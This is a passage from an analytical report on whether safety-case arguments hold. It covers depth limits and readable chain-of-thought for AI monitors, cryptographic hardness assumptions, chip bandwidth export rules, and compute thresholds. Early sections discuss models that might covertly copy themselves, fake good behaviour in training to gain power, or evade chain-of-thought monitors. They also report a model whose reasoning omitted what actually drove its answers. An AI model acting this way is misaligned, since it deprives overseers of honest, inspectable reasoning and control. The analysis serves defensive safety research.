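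Models also appear to be doing more reasoning in each pass. Engels and colleagues cite research showing that recent frontier models increasingly answer questions that require combining several facts, without writing out any steps. Developers can also train a model to do in one pass several steps that it used to write out, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that this leaves the model's depth unchanged. The amount of unwritten reasoning can therefore grow even when depth is constant.

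### Which harms need long reasoning

Sheffield and colleagues name several harmful tasks that seem to need a lot of serial thought. A model might start running copies of itself inside a company without permission, behave well in training to gain power later, or plan to disempower humanity. The model could consider many strategies in parallel, but Sheffield and colleagues argue that it would eventually have to develop one and revise it step by step. This is plausible, though nobody has measured how much serial thought any of these tasks requires.

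Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can do some bad things without much unwritten reasoning. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 required no clever plan, and a model able to release such an update could cause similar damage with one bad decision. A model can also recall dangerous information from its training data without working it out. Even a complicated plan may need little new reasoning if the model has already read most of it.

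A depth limit can therefore support the claim that a model cannot work out a long, unfamiliar plan without writing part of it down, but not the claim that the model is unable to do harm.

Researchers have not agreed on a margin either. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through recognisable words. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model could run 250 such passes between words and still qualify. Irving rejects this threshold as far too high. A developer can show that its model is no deeper than earlier ones, but it cannot show that the model is shallow enough until someone works out how much depth a dangerous plan needs.

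### Whether the written reasoning stays readable

A depth limit forces information through the tokens but does not determine what they mean. He and colleagues note that their theorems hold even if no human can understand the chain of thought. As with quantum key distribution, the proof covers a model of the system, and the safety claim also depends on a fact outside that model.

There is good reason to expect readable text, because developers first train language models to predict human writing, which teaches the models to use words roughly as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cautioned that later training, which rewards correct answers, gives the chain of thought a different purpose. They thought later training still had a small influence compared with the initial training, but expected that this could change if companies greatly increased the amount of later training.

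The model might also write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well a monitor, another AI model, could answer questions about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought alone. Across most lengths of text, the monitor did worse with Astra than with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were shorter, sometimes almost empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI concluded that Astra seemed to have less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words.

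The gap narrowed when the chains of thought were longer, as expected from the depth argument, because a monitor can read the steps that a model has to write down. But a gap remained in some tests about medical questions, where OpenAI had added a patient's opinion to the prompt and this shifted Astra's answers. Even in its longer chains of thought, Astra gave reasons that sounded independent of that opinion, so the text was readable but left out part of what had produced the answer.

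OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of Astra evading its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". If so, the depth argument would support a safety case somewhat for long tasks but hardly at all for short ones.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra writes less. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, while Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the depths of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, counted the same way.

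## Cryptography and the assumption that certain problems are hard

The theorems about shallow circuits depend partly on unproven conjectures, and encryption depends on such conjectures far more heavily. Nearly all deployed encryption relies on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody has a practical method for solving a certain mathematical problem. These assumptions have generally held up, but particular estimates of how long an attack would take have been wrong by enormous factors. In late 2026 two companies announced that their AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet still uses.

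### Why encryption rarely comes with a proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable. It combines each bit of the message with its own random key bit, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length. But the key has to be as long as the message and can be used only once. A company that encrypted one terabyte of model weights this way would have to hide a one-terabyte key, which is no easier than hiding the weights.

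Practical ciphers therefore use a short key, often of 256 bits. Trying every possible key is infeasible, but a faster method might exist. A proof that no fast method exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that a cipher is secure, because P ≠ NP concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find. Cryptographers instead publish a scheme, invite others to attack it, and come to trust it if the attacks fail.

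Public-key cryptography needs more specific assumptions. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. In RSA, the published key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the secret key. This relation makes the system useful, but mathematicians can also look for ways to exploit it. Ciphers such as AES have no public key to analyse, because their users share a single secret key.

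### Which AI safeguards inherit the assumption

At least three protections for AI systems depend on hard problems, and a mathematical discovery would affect each differently.

| Safeguard | What depends on a hard problem | What happens if somebody solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted model weights | The cipher, and any public-key method used to deliver its key | Thieves can read copies they stole years earlier |
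| Signed software | The signature that shows who issued an update | Attackers can forge new updates |
| Attestation | The signature with which a chip proves its identity or its software | Later checks prove nothing, though earlier ones remain valid |

A mathematical discovery that breaks a signature scheme would also do wider damage than a physical attack that extracts the key from one AI chip. The physical attack lets someone impersonate that chip, but the discovery would let them impersonate every chip that uses the scheme, so a location check based on signed replies would fail for all of them at once.

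Encrypted weights depend on a hardness assumption for the longest time. Suppose stolen weights would stay dangerous for ten years after the theft, and the company needs three years to replace its encryption. A copy stolen just before the replacement would have to stay unreadable until 13 years from now, so the assumption has to hold until then. The company can rely on fewer assumptions by delivering the key in person, because the secrecy of the weights then depends only on the cipher and not on a public-key method.

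### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

In August 1977 Scientific American published a message encrypted with RSA and a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, that readers would have to factor to decrypt it. RSA's inventors offered $100 for the answer. One of them, Ron Rivest, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 four researchers, helped by about 600 volunteers, factored RSA-129. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues), named after the decrypted message, describes the work and analyses why the estimate was so wrong.

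Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years assumed an imaginary computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result in a nanosecond. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* wrongly presents it as an estimate for the technology of 1977. Atkins and colleagues put the imaginary computer's speed at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second). A workstation of 1994 managed 35 mips, about 86,000 times slower, so faster machines can't explain the error in the estimate.

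The explanation is better factoring methods. Rivest could not recall how he had reached his figure. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used the fastest method with a published analysis at the time but miscounted a zero, and that the figure should have been 4 quadrillion years. They calculated that with the elliptic curve method, which was invented later, the imaginary computer would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than the original estimate.

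The team itself used another method, the quadratic sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder. A small example is the factoring of 1,649:

- 41² is 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649.
- 43² is 1,849, which leaves a remainder of 200.
- Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
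- The difference 114² − 80² = (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194 is therefore a multiple of 1,649.
- 34 and 1,649 have the common factor 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Computers can search for useful squares independently, which suited a project run by email. The volunteers' machines and a few parallel supercomputers collected 8.4 million of these relations in less than 220 days. One supercomputer then spent 45 hours looking for combinations whose product was a square. The first three combinations gave only the trivial factors, 1 and the number itself, but the fourth gave the two primes.

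| Method and machine | Time |
|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 125 digits, on the imaginary computer | 40 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method, on the imaginary computer | 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve, on the imaginary computer | Less than a day, if its memory was fast enough |
| Quadratic sieve, on one workstation of 1994 | 120 years |
| Quadratic sieve, on more than 1,600 pooled machines | About 7 months |

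Better algorithms more than account for the difference. Replacing the hypothetical computer with a real one lost much of the gain, and pooling recovered a factor of about 200.

The new methods also changed what a longer key was worth. The work that the quadratic sieve needs for a number n grows roughly as

L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

Real keys were then commonly 512-bit numbers, which have 155 digits. By this formula, a number of that size is only about 92 times as hard to factor as RSA-129. For an attacker who tried divisors one by one, it would be about ten trillion times as hard. After this experience, Atkins and colleagues chose not to make a firm prediction about 512-bit numbers, though they warned that an organisation with a few million dollars could probably factor one in a few months. Another team factored one in 1999.

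Factoring sufficiently long numbers is still hard for ordinary computers, and RSA's users have moved to longer keys, commonly 2,048 bits. The mistake was in estimating how many years a key of a particular size would last. A safety case usually needs such an estimate, since it has to claim that a particular key will last as long as the secret matters.

### The shrinking quantum computer

Also in 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. A quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, make frequent errors, so it takes many noisy qubits to act as one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware's speed and error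 rate.

The total work hardly changed. The 2019 design needed 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for 8 hours), and the 2025 design needs at most 168 million (1 million qubits for 168 hours). The improvement still helps an attacker greatly, because building the machine is the hard part, and someone who recorded an encrypted message years ago can easily wait another week to read it.

*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no such computer exists and that one may still be years away. Still, better methods alone cut the required number of qubits more than twentyfold in six years. A forecast based only on how quickly engineers add qubits would miss this, just as one based on faster processors would have missed what happened to RSA-129.

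### Anthropic's results on lattices

NIST's two main standards for post-quantum cryptography, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem resembles the school exercise of solving several equations for several unknown numbers. This is easy when the equations are exact, but if every equation is slightly wrong, the usual method of adding and subtracting them magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

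In an unstructured lattice scheme, all the coefficients in these equations are independent, so 512 equations with 512 unknowns require 262,144 separate numbers. A structured scheme generates the coefficients from a repeating pattern, and the smallest version of ML-KEM needs only 1,024 numbers to produce the same number of coefficients. This makes the scheme much more efficient, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

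On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased versions of its model Claude, that exploits this kind of structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, also published an assessment on 30 November.

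According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time grows roughly as

n<sup>poly(k) log n</sup>

where n is the size of each structured block, k determines how many blocks there are, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. To see why this matters, hold k fixed and set the unknown constants to one. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the number of steps from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>. If the time grew exponentially, as 2<sup>n</sup>, the same doubling would raise it from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

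The real constants are far from one. CIRG calculated that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes roughly 2<sup>143</sup> gates, so the new attack is far slower than attacks that were already impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing k while n stays at 256, but the speedup appears only as n grows.

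The estimate for the RSA-129 key was wrong, but people continued to believe that factoring is hard in general. The lattice result instead weakens a general belief and leaves the estimates for today's keys unchanged. That is reassuring for now, but CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack in the near future and does not know whether the improvements will reach practical systems. Anthropic said that its results had no practical consequences for present security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

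The results for unstructured lattices were more encouraging. Anthropic reported no better attack on the mainstream schemes, with ordinary or quantum computers, and its other papers strengthened the schemes' theoretical foundation. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the schemes are secure. A failed search for attacks is weaker evidence than a theorem, because its value depends on how hard the models searched and what they tried. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to disclose which cryptographic systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each.

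CIRG mentions another failed assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds roughly that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it, and researchers have since used the refutation to design algorithms that attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers. A discovery in one part of computer science can therefore weaken a cipher even when nobody is directly attacking it.

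### The undisclosed weaknesses

Unlike the lattice papers, a second set of findings was not public. On 2 December 2026 three US bodies, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

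On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which means they had always existed. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

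Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or, as Johnson points out, disclosed whether the findings weaken the assumptions or break them completely. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used family of public-key methods (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). By contrast, the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

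The NSA's guidance told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some used to secure websites and sign software, but it did not describe them as broken. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it also suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve temporarily where systems cannot yet change. That is hard to reconcile with a complete break of RSA, but it does not settle the matter, because the agency may have had other reasons for its wording.

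The announcement is a defeater of unknown size for a safety case. A developer who relies on an older public-key method can no longer treat the lack of published attacks as proof that nobody has one. "No immediate threat" may be true only because few people know the attack. It also describes only the present, and encrypted weights may have to stay secret for many years.

### Dates for replacing the old methods

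NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. An executive order of June 2026 had already set dates for federal agencies, as Matishak and Martin report, and NIST had published its own timetable in October. Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, meaning it will discourage their use before forbidding it.

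| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for new purchases for US national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2030 | Federal agencies finish changing how their most important systems agree on keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves |
| 2031 | Federal agencies finish changing digital signatures in their most important systems |
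| 2035 | Federal agencies finish the whole migration, and NIST then forbids the old methods |

The date for new purchases comes from EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). Some of the later dates may come earlier, because NIST is considering a faster schedule, according to Johnson's *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (2026). Johnson also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common elliptic-curve signature.

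The two companies that know what their models found had planned to take several more years and now intend to finish by mid-2027. Outsiders can learn more from this change than from the phrase "no immediate threat", though it doesn't prove that there is a serious break, since AI companies are unusually attractive targets and may find it easier than a government to change their systems. A developer without access to the findings has little reason to plan for a date later than mid-2027.

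### What decades of scrutiny are worth

Supporters of the present system can point out that cryptographers spend their careers trying to break important schemes and earn prestige when they succeed. A scheme that survives decades of these attempts has much better evidence behind it than an AI system that its developer tests for a few weeks before release. The joint statement itself describes surviving repeated attacks as the way systems earn trust.

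But the evidence comes from the effort spent, and AI changes how much effort fits into a year. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of the effect. If something has survived n periods, and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance that it survives another m at

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By this rule, a scheme that has survived 49 years of attack has about a 2% chance of failing in the next year. If AI fits 20 years of work at the earlier rate into that year, the chance rises to about 29%. These figures illustrate how a long record can become a poor guide to the next year even if nobody made a mistake in the past. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the factor of 20 and the rule ignores everything mathematicians know about a particular problem.

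The same arithmetic also helps defenders in the long run, because a scheme that survives such a year has withstood the equivalent of 69 years of testing. AI can build trust in good schemes faster as well as expose bad ones sooner, provided that the people who run the tests report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

Secrecy weakens the evidence that public scrutiny provides. For some time before December 2026, two companies knew of weaknesses in the affected methods that did not appear in the public record. They had good reason to wait, because publishing could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the methods. The companies also argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is a sound case for letting companies test their models on cryptography, but it also implies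 that an adversary may already have an attack that nobody has announced.

### Combining and replacing schemes

Users don't have to rely on a single assumption. In a hybrid key exchange, they mix the keys from two mathematical methods into one, as they could also do with a quantum key and a post-quantum one:

K = H(K<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>2</sub>)

where H is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that knowing only one of them does not help. Signatures can work the same way if the device insists on two valid ones. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and NIST's timetable confirms a route by which hybrid key exchange can receive official approval, according to Ivezic.

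How much security a hybrid adds depends on whether its parts could fail together. For now, pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method protects against an unexpected flaw in ML-KEM. But a large quantum computer would break the elliptic curve, and recorded messages would then depend on ML-KEM alone. A pair of post-quantum methods based on unrelated mathematics would be better for long-lived secrets. NIST has chosen a backup called HQC that, unlike ML-KEM, does not use lattices, but it is still unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out. Even unrelated problems are not fully independent if the same rapidly improving AI models are used to attack both.

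CIRG also recommends building systems whose owners can quickly replace any one scheme. Web services can do this with a software update, but an AI chip that performs attestation may have its signature method fixed in the hardware. The NSA warns that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could need costly replacement.

Updating a chip's software also requires a signature. If that signature scheme fails first, an attacker can forge updates as easily as the manufacturer can issue real ones. Designers can reduce this risk by signing updates with a method built only from hash functions, which are scrambling functions like H. NIST has standardised such methods, and they don't rely on factoring or lattice problems being hard. Their signatures are larger, but updates are large anyway and seldom needed.

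Replacing an encryption scheme does not protect copies that have already been stolen, because they keep the old encryption. For the encrypted drives that the draft SL5 standard allows, the company should use a long symmetric key that is never sent by a public-key method, and should guard the drives almost as carefully as if the weights on them were unencrypted.

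## Chip bandwidth limits and training-compute thresholds

Better training methods have weakened limits on AI hardware, much as better algorithms made RSA-129 far easier to factor than its inventors expected. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China based partly on the speed of their links to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained a leading model on chips with slower links. Laws in Europe and the United States also single out models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train, but developers can now build equally capable models with less. These limits can support claims about how much training a given stock of chips can do, but not the claim that a developer has no dangerous model.

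### Why large training runs need fast links

Training a large model takes too much computation for one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the standard method, copies of the model process different batches of text and combine their updates to the weights after each batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times a second. These frequent exchanges require chips packed closely together with high-bandwidth links, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains.

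Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research organisation takes the example of a model with 671 billion weights and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per weight, sending one set of corrections and receiving the combined result takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

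The run needs about 235,000 such exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

A model of this size also doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Developers often split each layer among several chips in the same server, a method called tensor parallelism. These chips have to exchange results within every layer, which requires the fastest links.

### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered a chip only if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

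Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling very fast processors to China if it slowed their links. It had already built the A800, a version of its A100 with links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training AI. The 2022 rule had restricted supercomputers and large installations but never the performance of the processors themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

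In October 2023 the United States dropped the link criterion. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explains that some chips outside the old limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Its main test restricts any chip that scores at least 4,800, however slow its links are. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also restricted if its performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from getting the same power by combining many smaller chips. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) says the test is meant to "preempt future workarounds".

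Nvidia responded with chips such as the H20, which the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described as "perfectly straddling the line". This time, Nvidia had to give up processing power to stay under the limit. The H200, which the rule restricted, has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The limit then changed for political reasons. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

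### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained its model V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the main part of the training took less than two months. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 outperformed other open models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models at the time.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token goes to 8 of them plus one that all tokens share. V3 therefore needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights every time. But the experts were spread over eight servers, so the chips had to keep sending tokens to one another, which took about as long as the computation.

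DeepSeek made three main changes to cope with the links:

- It scheduled the work so that the chips calculated on one part of the data while another part was travelling, which hid nearly all the communication time.
- It let each token visit at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the slower network between servers only once for each server it visited, and the faster links inside the server then passed it on.
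- It avoided tensor parallelism in training, because the H800's links made it inefficient.

These measures used some of the chips' computing capacity. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication occupied up to 20 of each chip's processing units during training. An H800 has 132, so this was up to 15% of the chip, although an H100 would also have needed some units for communication. The bandwidth limit also took up engineers' time and restricted the design of the model. Nobody has published the same training run on H100s, so the total loss is unknown.

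V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That sum excludes earlier research and experiments, but it shows that slower links between chips did not make the final run unaffordable.

The link limit therefore made training harder but did not stop DeepSeek from training a model as good as V3. The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same efficiency, a full 16,384-chip cluster could have done eight times as much training in the same time.

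A safety case based on the 2022 rule would have had accurate evidence, since the H800's links really were slower, but it would have wrongly assumed that slow links prevent the training of leading models. There were earlier signs that buyers could work around weak links. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some of Nvidia's customers had bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them to train AI, against the company's terms.

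### Training across distant sites

DeepSeek's chips still shared a building and a fast network. Other researchers have tried to train models across distant sites. In their best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange anything. The sites then combine the total changes to each copy. According to Epoch AI, sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500. They can send even less data by using fewer bits for each change or sending only the largest changes, and they can keep training while the data is in transit.

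*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates what this means for a model with 5 billion weights at two data centres, if each training step takes one second:

| Method | Link speed to keep chips busy 50% of the time | Link speed to keep chips busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85 gigabits per second | 183 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.0 | 3.0 |
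| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit corrections | 0.26 | 0.75 |

The best version needs about 240 times less bandwidth than standard training at the 90% level. In a practical test, researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard tests. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, presents the method as a way to keep large training runs going when hardware fails, because thousands of chips no longer have to stay almost perfectly synchronised.

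Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the public internet. For INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, each site trained alone for about 38 minutes, and then the sites spent 7 minutes exchanging results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a later project, the 72-billion-weight Covenant-72B, compressed its corrections to the weights by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing.

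At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these projects completed so far had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips, but it is optimistic that bandwidth will not be the obstacle.

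Using more sites also wastes computation. Experiments suggest that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result. Nobody has tested this with that many sites.

Large companies face fewer of these difficulties because they can lay dedicated fibre between their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies have already trained several frontier models, each across more than one data centre. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, could share a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, though it expects companies to build larger single sites first.

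*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using slow links as a safeguard. Chips would be placed in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's written answers but not the corrections needed to train with other groups. Like a cap on data leaving a building, this relies on text being much smaller than weights, and inspectors would not need to see the owner's code. But the corrections can be compressed, so the margin is much smaller than their raw size suggests. An inspector who ignored compression as good as Covenant-72B's would set the cap more than a hundred times too high, and longer intervals between exchanges would increase the error.

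Communication also limits training inside a single site, but only at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will hinder runs above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is 2,000 times the training-compute threshold in European law, so this limit, like the minimum energy of computing, is too distant to support a claim about present models.

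### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, however the chips are connected. For most language models, developers can estimate this number as

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

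The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its developer must then carry out safety evaluations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 was in force from October 2023 until January 2025 and required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

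Rahman gives these figures for well-known models, with Epoch AI's estimates for the two from OpenAI:

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (estimate) | Yes | No |

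DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the computation needed to reach the European threshold, and less than a tenth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, even GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, was below the American threshold.

### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every h months, a model that once took C<sub>0</sub> will take

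C = C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

after t months. The best-known estimate of h comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It found a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. The figure cited in RAND's study of algorithmic secrets, a threefold reduction each year, is almost the same as the central estimate.

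For a model that first took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the range matters a great deal:

| Halving time | FLOP needed two years later | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 year 5 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years 3 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 years 11 months |

In all three cases, the law covers the original model, but an equally capable model two years later falls well below the threshold. The study measured how well models predict text, so the computation needed for particular dangerous abilities could fall faster or more slowly. Individual developers can also differ widely from the average. An eight-month halving time predicts that the computation needed will fall by a factor of about 1.5 over five months, but V3 used 11.5 times less computation than Llama 3.1 405B.

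Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up. At the central estimate, 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after four years, which would cover many small developers with harmless models. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, it can still cover more models of little concern every year, because spending on training has grown so quickly, while missing efficient models that matter.

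### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Developers can also give a model abilities that its own training total does not fully reflect, for example by distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. This teacher model may be much larger or may have had extra training that used a lot of compute, and the new model can imitate its worked solutions instead of discovering them itself. DeepSeek used distillation to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of a model from its R1 series, and reported a notable improvement. The final stage of V3's training, which included this step, took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. That total does not include the work that went into the teacher.

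A law can include some of the missing computation in its training-compute total. The introductory text of the EU AI Act says the total should include generating synthetic data, which would cover producing the teacher's answers. It does not mention training the teacher, and the teacher may belong to another company.

Extra computation when people use a model is a separate problem for training-compute thresholds, because it happens after the training total is final. Many current models improve their answers by writing long chains of thought, or by making several attempts and choosing the best. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight when a model is in use, compared with six in training. V3 would therefore need about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for a direct answer of 500 tokens and a hundred times as much for 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning may produce a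 much better answer without changing the model's legal status.

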